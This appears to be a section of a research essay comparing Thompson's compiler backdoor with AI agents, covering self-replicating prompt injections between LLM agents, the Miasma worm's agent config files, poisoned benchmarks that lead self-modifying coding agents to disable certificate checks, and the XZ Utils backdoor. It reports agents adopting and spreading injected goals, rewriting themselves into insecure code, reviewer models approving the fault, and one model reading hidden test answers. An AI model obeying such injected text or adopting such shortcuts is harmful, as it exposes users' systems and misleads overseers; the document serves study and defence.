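| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 0.98 |

The share of surviving chains halves about every two hops for GPT-5.6 Luna, but would take more than thirty hops to halve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if the rate held that long. Goals that would weaken security spread less well than the usual, mostly harmless mixture of goals. The share of runs that reached a second hop fell from 57% to 33% for Luna, but only from 93% to 89% for DeepSeek.

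An assistant stops spreading the goal when its memory drops the carrying instruction, even if it still remembers the goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants stored the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the carrying instruction to pass it on. The others often lost the instruction by rewording it. An assistant that remembers only the goal may still act on it, but it no longer sends its documents to the service, so the service cannot restore the text. Similarly, a Thompson compiler with a broken copying routine could still insert a backdoor into the login program, but it would not pass that ability on to the next compiler it builds.

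The researchers argue that the assistant does the real copying, because it has to remember the goal, write it into a draft and decide to call the service. But the service repairs the decay that rewriting would normally cause, so the figures in the table don't measure how well a model can copy the text unaided. A smaller experiment tested this with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and no outside service, running 30 of the simulated groups twice. The text infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. The estimated chance of continuing at each hop was 0.73, close to the 0.74 for messages in *AgentWorm*, but the models and tasks are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

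The unaided text disappeared mostly because assistants left it out of the documents they wrote. Assistants that had the text in memory omitted it from 32% of their documents at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. Among the documents that still carried it, the directions for copying were word for word the same in 72 to 80% of cases. Only 14 documents carried the text at the second hop and 5 at the third, so the later figures are rough, but they suggest a different kind of loss from the gradual weakening that Zhang and colleagues observed. An assistant asked for a handover note has no particular reason to include an unrelated rule about documents.

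Low exposure also limited the spread. In the main experiment, assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. The researchers therefore built three larger groups of 30 people, each starting with three infected documents. In these groups, the goal reached 60 to 80% of the assistants with Luna and 90 to 100% with the two most vulnerable models. Assistants infected early on passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, enough for the infection to grow.

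Infections were distributed very unevenly around those averages. More than half of the infected assistants (53%) infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. This matters for repositories because every agent on a project reads the same instruction files. A self-copying text in such a file would easily reach readers, and its spread would depend mainly on whether agents carried it into other repositories.

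The experiments don't show that this has happened, or would happen easily. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions EVOMAL, a separate study of poisoned add-ons for coding agents, which tried a similar cycle through social-media posts, but no text reached a second hop. Finding a successful text by automated search took 109 test runs and under $2 of model use for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for Luna. The researchers gave up on a stronger model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost, and did not try the strongest assistants available. They conclude that better models make such an attack more expensive but not impossible. The Luna result supports this, but it is a single case, and a serious attacker could easily afford $199.

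### Texts that demand an exact copy

If rewriting destroys most instructions, the ones that last should be those that get a model not to rewrite them. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed this in an evolutionary search, in which one model repeatedly altered a set of texts and kept those that spread best among other agents. Some texts promoted a belief, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over people. Others were requests for an action, such as creating a file containing an advertisement.

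They first tested texts of the first kind on teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent started with the belief and could only send messages. With some models, the other agents stopped programming, took up the cause and recorded it in their memory files. But when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who would have had to convince the rest, the belief seldom spread further. Much of the success in the full team therefore came from a single persistent source rather than a chain of copies.

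The second experiment removed that source. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files, so each new carrier had to persuade the next agent itself. Over ten hops, many texts kept spreading but changed in content. A text about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. One about American dominance became a remark on the agents' dependence on ordinary Linux computers. Agents retold the message in their own words, and each retelling made it easier for agents to accept.

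This looks like the reverse of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the goal often outlived the directions for copying. The difference comes from how the two teams counted. Papadopoulos and colleagues continued a chain only from agents whose files still contained something likely to be passed on, on any subject, so every text they followed had kept its ability to spread. Both results show that the harmful part of a text and the part that copies it don't always survive together, and an attacker needs both.

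In the search, the texts that kept their content over many hops told each agent to copy some or all of the text word for word. The researchers compare these texts to quines, the self-printing programs from which Thompson built his backdoor. The comparison is limited because a quine's output follows from the rules of its programming language, whereas an agent can decline to copy, skip a paragraph or forget. Even so, the texts that asked for an action spread at a fairly steady rate from the second hop onwards, as one would expect if most copies were exact.

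How often the text spread depended heavily on where an agent stored it. Most carriers put it in a file that the harness loads into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else. In the next session, 55% of these agents infected the agent they met. Among carriers that stored the text in another file, 17% did, and the rest failed mainly because they never mentioned it. An instruction file like AGENTS.md also loads automatically, so a self-copying text would spread more easily from there than from a comment deep in the code.

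The texts spread less when agents had a programming task, because the agents often focused on the project and failed to pass the text on. This is encouraging for coding agents, which nearly always have a task. Harmful texts also spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, deleting the text from its own settings and warning the other agent. Capability alone did not explain the differences between models, since GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

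A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to ideas evolved to get round it. Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*. Zhang and colleagues tested security advice from OpenClaw's users, and the strictest version reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts per round, that still gives an R of 1.85. The studies used different models and attacks, so the difference has no single explanation. One likely cause is that the worm's text was in the same trusted file as the warning, where the model gave both equal weight and tended to follow the more specific one.

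There is little sign so far of such spread outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no text that had spread very successfully. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal attack-testing system, GPT-Red, had generated self-copying injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into their own emails and files, but only in simulated environments. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same disclosure, adds code comments to the list of carriers.

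### Miasma, a worm that did not need the model

A worm called Miasma spread through real repositories with the help of coding agents' files. In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations after Miasma planted malicious files in them. The worm got in with credentials that attackers had compromised earlier, according to *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories in the wider campaign.

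SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of the commits, which was disguised as a routine dependency update and added six files. One was a program of about 4.3 megabytes, mostly encrypted, that searched the developer's machine for passwords and access keys to cloud services, package repositories and GitHub. The other five only started that program. Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of starter file, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, the VS Code editor and three package managers. All seven contained the same short command. Depending on the tool, it ran when a developer opened the folder, began an agent session, ran the tests or installed the project's dependencies. In most cases, the tool first asked the developer once whether to trust the project.

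The harness ran the command, as it would run any start-up command in its settings. The language model didn't have to read the file, follow it or write it out again. This can look like agents obeying an instruction, because the files belonged to coding agents and the agents' software acted on them. In Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra's terms, these were files that execute rather than files that instruct.

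If the model in every affected agent were replaced with one that ignored all text in the repository, AgentWorm would stop at its first step, because no agent would edit its own settings on request. Miasma would keep spreading, because three of its seven starter files were for package managers, which don't use a model. Better training or a warning in the prompt, which had a large effect on the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, would make no difference to Miasma either.

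Miasma also didn't have the copying problems of text that passes through a model, because a program can duplicate its files exactly. The differences SafeDep saw between versions, such as new encryption keys, came from rebuilding the program. Miasma is closer to Induc, the virus that altered copies of Delphi, than to anything in the experiments with language models. It does show that coding agents' configuration files are a convenient way to start a program on a developer's machine.

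An attacker can combine the two methods. When Papadopoulos and colleagues made their agents communicate through a simulated social network, the texts stopped spreading because agents trusted posts less and diluted the message when they repeated it. The texts spread moderately with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, but only when an ordinary script did part of the copying. The package and web-page routes in *AgentWorm* also leave the copying to something other than the model. With this design, the attacker still has to persuade the model once at each step, but the model no longer has to remember the text or repeat it correctly, which is where most of the unaided chains failed.

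## An experiment with coding agents that rewrite themselves

The texts in those experiments spread between agents that other people had built and maintained. The comparison with Thompson is closest when an agent edits its own program. Roesner and Kohno tested this case in September 2026 by giving three self-modifying coding agents practice tasks that rewarded a security fault, then checking whether later versions repeated the fault in ordinary work.

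### How an agent rewrites itself

A self-modifying coding agent of this kind changes its harness and leaves the model alone. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness, including any saved memory. Each generation replaces Σ with an edited version, while θ stays fixed. Σ is an ordinary code repository, so people can read every change. One round works like this:

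1. The current version attempts a benchmark, a set of tasks that a program can score automatically.
2. A model reads the logs and scores and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent edits its own files to carry out the proposal.
4. The new version attempts the benchmark, and its score affects which version the next round starts from.

The three systems differ in what proposes the change and how they choose the next starting point. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), called the DGM, keeps every working version in an archive. It usually picks a high-scoring version as the parent of the next one, but sometimes picks a weaker version in case that leads to a better one. A model with a fixed prompt studies the parent's logs and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then programs. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real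 GitHub problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always let the best version so far write the next one. Their system, SICA, ranks versions by

```
U = 0.5 × s + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, t/300))
```

where s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. An edit that turns complete failure into complete success adds 0.5 to U. That is as much as making a $10, five-minute agent free and instant. No term measures security. Three language-model reviewers with different prompts also examine each proposed change.

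The newest system is a successor to the DGM. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combine a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both of them. The meta agent can therefore change how it makes changes. Its first instruction is a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. It cannot change the model, the benchmark, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents. This rule gives each archived version the weight

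```
w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)
```

where a is its score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. Suppose the three best versions pass every task, so that m is 1. A version that also passes every task is then about 200 times as likely to become a parent as one that passes two tasks in five, if both have produced equally many offspring.

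Benchmark scores guide how all three systems change, so whoever writes the benchmark has some influence over what the agent becomes. The DGM's developers had warned that improving an agent for benchmark scores alone might accidentally introduce vulnerabilities. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed such accidental vulnerabilities when agents created and reused tools. Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could introduce one deliberately.

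### Tasks that reward a security fault

In their experiment, the agent starts clean, and the attacker cannot change its code, harness or model. The attacker only supplies the benchmark, perhaps by publishing a new one or distributing an altered copy of a well-known one.

The main benchmark concerns HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that most websites use. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and the program that connects to it checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate. Without this check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. In Python, the safe version of the code is also the shorter one:

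```
# checks the certificate
urllib.request.urlopen(url).read()

# does not check it
ctx = ssl._create_unverified_context()
urllib.request.urlopen(url, context=ctx).read()
```

Roesner and Kohno wrote five small tasks, such as completing a function that reads a web page. All the test servers present self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for, so a solution passes only if it turns off certificate checking. Doing so is sometimes legitimate, for instance on a company's internal test server. The task descriptions don't mention the self-signed certificates, so the agent learns about them only from error messages. A clean version of the benchmark has the same five tasks, but its servers present trusted certificates.

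After several generations on one of these benchmarks, each agent attempted ten held-out tasks, which it had never practised on. It attempted each task three times, producing 30 solutions. The tasks involved ordinary public addresses with valid certificates and gave no hint about security. Because the certificates were valid, code that skipped the certificate check worked as well as code that performed it, so a normal test would not reveal the difference.

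The certificate benchmark was one of five candidates. A full DGM run takes roughly 1,000 model calls, so the researchers first ran trials that needed fewer calls, and dropped three candidates. In one of these, the starting agent, when it used one of the two models, left out an access check in six of ten solutions even on the clean tasks, so poisoning would have added little. In another, the tasks contained a dangerous way of evaluating formulas, but the agent's proposals nearly always replaced it with a safe one. The researchers had also hoped to include unsafe code without rewarding it, but found that the most effective tasks were ones that only unsafe code could pass.

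### Results on ordinary tasks

The table gives the number of unsafe held-out solutions, with one figure for each run. A dash means there was no run.

| System | Model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | – |
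| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | – |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

Seven of the eleven poisoned runs produced an agent that turned off the check every time, and the other four produced agents that never did. All eight clean runs produced safe agents, so the poisoned tasks caused the fault.

The researchers obtained the DGM results only after changing its prompt. In the original prompt, the DGM's developers asked for general improvements and discouraged changes that suit only one kind of task, to stop agents from overfitting to a benchmark. In preliminary runs with this prompt, the agent improved its workflow but never built the kind of tool the attack needs. The researchers then removed the discouragement and added a suggestion to build tools that write reusable code into solutions. An attacker in their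 scenario could not have made these changes, so the unaltered DGM withstood the attack. The original prompt's security benefit seems to have been accidental.

Even with the altered prompt, the attack required the agent to build a tool that produced unsafe code and then use it on new tasks. Qwen did both, and in its first run the tool turned off the check unconditionally. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that was unsafe by default, but never used it and wrote safe code itself. Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, tried to fix the certificate errors properly. In one run it built a tool that searched for the certificates of trusted authorities, and in the other it built a tool that would turn off the check only on request.

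The same Sonnet model produced unsafe agents in SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts the researchers left unaltered. In these two systems, the agents mostly rewrote their own instructions instead of building tools. In SICA, Sonnet wrote that self-signed certificates were common in test environments and that the agent should provide a way to turn off certificate checking "when needed". Later versions turned it off on every held-out task. Hyperagents acquired such an instruction within three generations in both runs. Strong models are therefore not automatically safer, and the harness matters. Roesner and Kohno cannot say which features of the harness caused the difference, because the systems differ in many ways.

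The fault also carried over to tasks quite unlike the practice tasks. The researchers wrote five tasks in which a web request was a minor detail, such as installing a package or finding a city's coordinates. When the descriptions included "over HTTPS", the seven compromised agents turned off the check in 101 of 105 solutions. When only the web address indicated HTTPS, they turned it off in 92 of 105. The original agents never turned it off. Even the name `secure_fetch` didn't stop a compromised Hyperagents agent from turning off the check.

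Other weaknesses spread less reliably. One benchmark rewarded agents for ignoring the digital signature on JSON Web Tokens, small packages of data that websites often use to identify a logged-in user. Without a signature check, anyone can forge a token. A second benchmark rewarded an unsafe way of loading YAML configuration files that can let a file run code. A third required programs to contain a hidden command that returned every stored record.

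| Weakness | DGM with an altered prompt (Qwen) | SICA (Qwen) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored signatures | 43/48 | 15/48 | 35/48 |
| Unsafe file loading | 30/30 | 9/30, milder form | 23/30, milder form |
| Hidden command | 12/30, 0/30 | Never acquired | Never acquired |

Code that turns off a certificate check is common in Python tutorials and test scripts. A model can already write it and can easily mistake it for a general solution to connection errors. A hidden command has no such ordinary use, and agents usually treated it as a peculiarity of one project. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified the missing command as the reason for their failures but did not adopt it as a rule. The one partial success came with Qwen in the DGM, and most of that agent's other solutions were too malformed to run.

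### What the reviewers did

SICA's review committee saw the certificate instruction before it took effect and let it through. In the Qwen runs, all three reviewers supported making the change "universal and unconditional", and they discussed complexity and testing but not security. In the Sonnet run, the agent that was rewriting the system called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed unconditional.

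None of the three harnesses included instructions for its models to consider security, so the researchers added a fourth reviewer to SICA and instructed it to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. This reviewer approved the first change on the grounds that it applied only to test environments and that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. Half of the held-out solutions were then unsafe. In the next generation, the reviewer objected and required the agent to check certificates first and turn off the check only if the connection failed. After that, all the held-out solutions were safe.

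That rule is weaker than it sounds, because an impostor's certificate would also fail the check, and code that followed the rule literally would then connect to the impostor without checking. The held-out tasks could not expose this problem if every server had a valid certificate. The test was run only once, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees the benchmark scores may come to accept a fault for the same reasons the agent did.

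Dedicated reviewers can still help. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes agents that write their own safety tools, with a separate model auditing each tool before reuse. In programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, the audit cut the share of risky tools from 44.78% to 8.20%. Another language model judged which tools were risky, so these figures also depend on that model's judgement. An attacker would still succeed if their faulty tool were among the 8.20%.

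### Whether more practice removes the fault

Thompson's backdoor survived recompilation from clean source. To look for something similar, Roesner and Kohno took one compromised agent from each system and let it go on improving itself under four conditions:

- The poisoned tasks continued, as a control.
- The clean twin replaced them.
- CWEval, a benchmark for both working and secure code, replaced them. The researchers added a certificate task because it had none.
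- A purpose-built benchmark replaced them. It copied the style of the poisoned tasks but penalised solutions that turned off the check.

The table gives the number of unsafe held-out solutions after this further practice.

| Further practice | DGM with an altered prompt (Qwen) | SICA (Qwen) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Clean twin | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
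| CWEval with a certificate task | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Purpose-built benchmark | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The clean twin failed because its servers have trusted certificates, so a solution passes whether or not it checks them. An agent version that lost the bad instruction would therefore score no better than one that kept it.

CWEval failed for a less obvious reason. The added task was to write a function that fetches data from an address. Like the rest of CWEval, it included no security hints. It also did not mention HTTPS, and the program received the address only when it ran. The compromised agents had tied the fault to HTTPS, so about half the time they wrote safe code and passed the task without changing themselves. They then turned off the check on the held-out tasks, where HTTPS was visible. A defender using such a benchmark might conclude that an agent had improved when it still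 had the faulty instruction.

The purpose-built benchmark worked because the people who built it knew the fault and its trigger. Even so, only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely, noting that it had "removed harmful SSL bypass instructions". SICA rewrote the instruction so that the agent would normally check certificates but could skip the check for self-signed ones. The DGM agent added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it for eight of the 30 solutions.

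An outdated score can also keep a faulty program in use, so better tests help only if the system applies them to the versions it already has. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly optimise programs that check permissions, using selection code from the DGM and another system. They then changed the permission rules so that some shortcuts that had passed every test became unsafe. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive contained a correct one. After the researchers rescored the archive and continued the search, the original tests found no unsafe programs still in use, but a separate set of tests found three.

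The same difficulty appears without an attacker. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a series of simulated trading tasks to agents with editable memories or skills, then reversed a relationship that the agents had learned. None of the methods they tested reliably replaced the old rule with a correct one.

### How this compares with Thompson's compiler

Unlike the fault in Thompson's compiler, which was in the binary, the fault here is in readable instructions or Python tools. Anyone who opened the compromised Hyperagents prompt could find the line about turning off certificate checks. The unsafe code is just as visible in the agent's output, where an ordinary security scanner could find it. So the second premise of the comparison, that a fault can pass to the successor without showing in what people review, holds only if people review neither the agent's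 own files nor the code it writes. SICA's committee shows that a reviewer can also read a fault and approve it, which is a different failure from Thompson's.

Cleaning the files should also have a different effect than it did with Thompson's backdoor, which the old binary put back at every rebuild. The agents have nothing that corresponds to that binary. Their model never changes and the harness runs from its source files, so restoring clean files should restore a clean agent. Roesner and Kohno did not test this and left the repair to further practice. The instruction might return if the agent went back to the poisoned tasks, but it would then come from the tasks, not the old agent.

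The fault lasted because each new version starts as a copy of its parent, and a line stays unchanged until somebody or something edits it. The agent contained no instructions to hide the fault, defend it or restore it after deletion. This also distinguishes the experiment from the one in *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where agents copied harmful code into new tools of their own and three of six models stayed infected after the researchers removed the planted originals.

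The DGM and Hyperagents also keep their earlier versions, including the clean one they started from, so a defender who discovers the fault can go back. In Ritchie's account, a binary from another system ended Thompson's backdoor in much the same way. Going back may not be enough if the agent has since saved notes or produced other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback must cover everything derived from the faulty item. Restoring an old version of the agent would not repair programs it had already written for its users.

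A language model recognises a web request from its meaning, whereas Thompson's code matched exact lines of text, so the certificate fault carried over to tasks with new names and purposes. But the model may also ignore the instruction, as gpt-oss-120b ignored its tool. Whether the attack succeeded depended on the combination of weakness, model and harness, which the attacker would not fully control.

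The attacker only has to get a benchmark accepted, which is easier than replacing a compiler that people already use, as Thompson had to do. But the resulting fault is less useful to the attacker, because a missing certificate check helps only someone who can intercept the connection, whereas Thompson's password opened any account. The hidden command was the weakness most like Thompson's password, and the agents were least likely to adopt it.

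### How much the evidence supports

The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would. All 30 solutions in a run come from one evolved agent, so a result of 30/30 shows that this agent is consistent but gives little evidence about whether a new run would produce another like it. Most combinations of system and model had two poisoned runs. The signature and file-loading results come from one run per system, as does each result in the persistence experiment.

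The three systems are research projects, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production code that comes from them. Roesner and Kohno replaced some of the systems' original models, partly to save money. Only Sonnet 4.5 ran in all three systems. Newer models might resist the attack better or find new ways to pass the tests. In early runs, Sonnet found the hidden tests and model answers in the repository's history, and reading the unsafe answers made it more susceptible to the attack. The researchers fixed this leak before the main experiment.

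The experiment differs most from a realistic attack in its benchmark, which contained only five tasks, all poisoned, so the fault was the agent's main obstacle to a perfect score. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would probably hide a few such tasks among hundreds of normal ones, and the researchers did not test that. By SICA's formula, passing five more tasks out of 500 adds only 0.005 to U. If the same edit also made the agent six seconds slower per problem, it would cancel the gain.

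## The XZ Utils backdoor and how its author won trust

Roesner and Kohno assumed that an attacker could persuade people to adopt a poisoned benchmark. In the XZ Utils attack, most of the effort went into persuading people to adopt the harmful version. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor to the small open-source project and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they published two releases with a backdoor that could have let them run commands on many Linux servers.

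The case mainly tests the third premise of the comparison, that people trust a new version because they trusted the one before it.

### From first patch to maintainer

XZ Utils compresses files, and other programs can use its library, liblzma, to do the same. Lasse Collin had maintained the project since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes the project as quiet, with about ten active people in its chat channel, and suggests that this made it attractive to an attacker.

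Jia Tan's first contribution, on October 29, 2021, was a small settings file for text editors, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). A second patch came a month later and seemed to fix a problem with making builds repeatable. More harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

That April, complaints about the project's slow pace began to appear on its mailing list under other names. "Jigar Kumar" protested that patches waited for years, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems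 limited what he could do. Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand the main version to somebody else. By June 29, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux counted eight newcomers in this period on a list that previously had 29 active users, and six of the newcomers never wrote again. The researchers found no direct link between the accounts, however, so the case for a coordinated campaign rests on timing and on what the messages asked for.

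Jia Tan's powers grew step by step over the next year and a half. The dates in the table are Cox's.

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2022 | Membership of the project's organisation on GitHub |
| November 30, 2022 | Bug reports, through an address that reached both maintainers |
| By December 30, 2022 | The right to add changes to the repository directly |
| March 18, 2023 | The right to publish releases, starting with version 5.4.2 |
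| March 20, 2023 | Reports from Google's automatic bug-finding service |
| January 19, 2024 | Control of the project's web pages |

Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022 and write that Jia Tan set up the GitHub organisation. Whichever date is right, Jia Tan had been publishing XZ releases for about a year before the first one with a backdoor.

Most of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. They reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions more often than Collin did, and kept the build system running. Documentation and translations made up more of their changes than program code did. Przymus and Durieux suspect that automatic tools produced many of the translations, because there were so many languages. They count eight of the 1,020 commits in their dataset as malicious, all from 2024, so anyone who checked Jia Tan's history at the end of 2023 would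 have found a diligent volunteer.

One earlier change is harder to judge. In June 2023, someone using the name Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a function when a program starts. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. The change gave a small but real speedup, and the backdoor later depended on it. Someone using Jansen's name next appeared in public in March 2024, urging Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the second backdoored release.

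### The two backdoored releases

Jia Tan hid the backdoor in places that people had little reason to inspect. On February 23, 2024, they added new binary files to the project's test folder. Developers test compression libraries on unusual files, including damaged ones, and a note in the folder had long explained that many of its files were made by hand and had no source code. Two of the new files contained the backdoor and the scripts to install it, compressed and scrambled, and did nothing until they were unpacked.

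The code that unpacked the backdoor was only in the release tarball, the archive a project publishes for others to build from. XZ tarballs normally contain build files that are missing from the repository, because packaging tools generate them, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself. Jia Tan published the tarball for version 5.6.0 on February 24 with an altered copy of a standard build file. *The xz attack shell script* (Cox, 2024) describes the changes as fairly plausible at first sight. They raise the file's version number, update the copyright year and add some obscure lines.

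When a distribution built its package from this tarball, four things happened:

1. The altered build file searched the source folders for a test file with a certain marker, undid a simple swap of bytes and ran the script inside.
2. That script extracted a longer script from the second test file.
3. The longer script checked its surroundings. It continued only on Linux machines with the common x86-64 type of processor, with the usual GNU tools, and during a package build for Debian, Red Hat or a related system. Otherwise it stopped, and the build produced a normal library.
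4. If the checks succeeded, the script extracted about 88,000 bytes of ready-made machine code and edited the build instructions to include it in liblzma.

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which starts and manages services. The systemd library they used for this loaded liblzma, which OpenSSH does not otherwise use. The new code therefore ran inside the SSH server as it started, and substituted the attacker's version of a function that checks login keys. Somebody with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in, while everyone else's logins continued to work.

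On February 29 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, a change that Cox thinks would have defeated the attack. Systemd's maintainers accepted it on March 5. Meanwhile, users of Red Hat's distributions saw errors from Valgrind, a memory-checking tool, that pointed to the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then replaced the test files, saying that the old ones came from random data and that a fixed starting value would make the new ones reproducible. Version 5.6.1 followed on March 9.

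The new release could also load scripts from test files added later. The researcher Gynvael Coldwind calls this an "extension/patching" system in an analysis that Solar Designer (2024) posted to a security mailing list. Jia Tan could have changed the backdoor by adding a test file, which would have attracted less attention than replacing an old one a second time. Coldwind found no such file in either release.

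### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund had also seen Valgrind errors in liblzma, and he traced the delay to the same library. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but he then compared the project's tarball with its repository and found the line that existed only in the tarball.

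Freund told Debian and other distributions privately on March 28, 2024, and published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The backdoor was harder to investigate because it stayed inactive when he started the SSH server from an ordinary terminal, and it detected some debugging tools. A side effect of the running program led him to it, much as a growing compiler had revealed Thompson's backdoor at Bell Labs.

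By then the releases had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Debian had adopted 5.6.1 on March 27, after requests made under unfamiliar names, including Jansen, and Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it the next day. Arch Linux and Gentoo do not modify OpenSSH in the way the attack required. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker timed the release for Red Hat's next enterprise version, due at the end of April. They know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

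Going back to an older version was awkward because package managers install the release with the highest number. Debian therefore distributed version 5.4.5 as "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* mentions similar difficulties in other distributions.

In August 2025, the security company Binarly reported that about 35 images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection of container images, still contained the backdoor after the clean-up. A container image is a stored set of system files that people use to start programs or build further images. A dozen of the affected images were old Debian ones, and other people had built the rest on images like these. Debian's maintainers left theirs online as historical records, reasoning that containers rarely run an SSH server and that users should choose newer images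 anyway.

### Why it could not renew itself

The XZ backdoor spread because distributions built packages from the tarball and passed them on, and other people built images on top of those packages. Unlike a self-reproducing backdoor, the code in liblzma did not write itself into other programs or the next version of XZ.

Thompson's compiler reinserted its backdoor whenever someone rebuilt it from clean source. The XZ backdoor did not alter the compiler, so clean XZ source produced a clean library even on a machine with the backdoored version installed. Even so, Debian stopped its package builds on March 30 and reinstalled the build machines from its stable version. Cox guesses that Debian's developers feared the malicious code had escaped the isolated environments where Debian builds packages. If the code had altered Debian's compilers, it could have started a self-reproducing backdoor like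 Thompson's, but the published analyses describe no code that altered compilers.

The backdoor was also easier to remove because it had two parts, an altered build file and a set of test files, and neither worked without the other. Arch Linux made its package safe on March 28 by building from the repository, which lacked the altered build file. Deleting the test files would have worked too. The fourth premise, that cleaning what people review does not remove the fault, therefore does not hold for XZ. People could have cleaned it through publicly available files if they had known which ones to suspect.

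The backdoor survived from 5.6.0 to 5.6.1 because Jia Tan made both releases. The test files would have stayed in the repository, but somebody had to put the altered build file into each new tarball. Jia Tan's position could have lasted for years. On March 20, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the XZ code in the Linux kernel. Cox comments that the attack was not "at trusting trust levels yet", but that the listing would have brought it a step closer.

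Cleaning up after Jia Tan took longer than removing the backdoor, because Collin had to check nearly three years of contributions, most of them harmless. He also reverted some changes that nobody could show to be malicious, including the function-choosing feature from Jansen's patches. A coding agent that has worked on a project for months would leave the same problem if it had followed a bad instruction, since everything it did while following that instruction would be suspect.

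The XZ backdoor is good evidence of how a compromise can enter a trusted software supply and how far it can spread through ordinary copying. It doesn't show whether a compromise can survive a rebuild from clean source, because it was not designed to do that.

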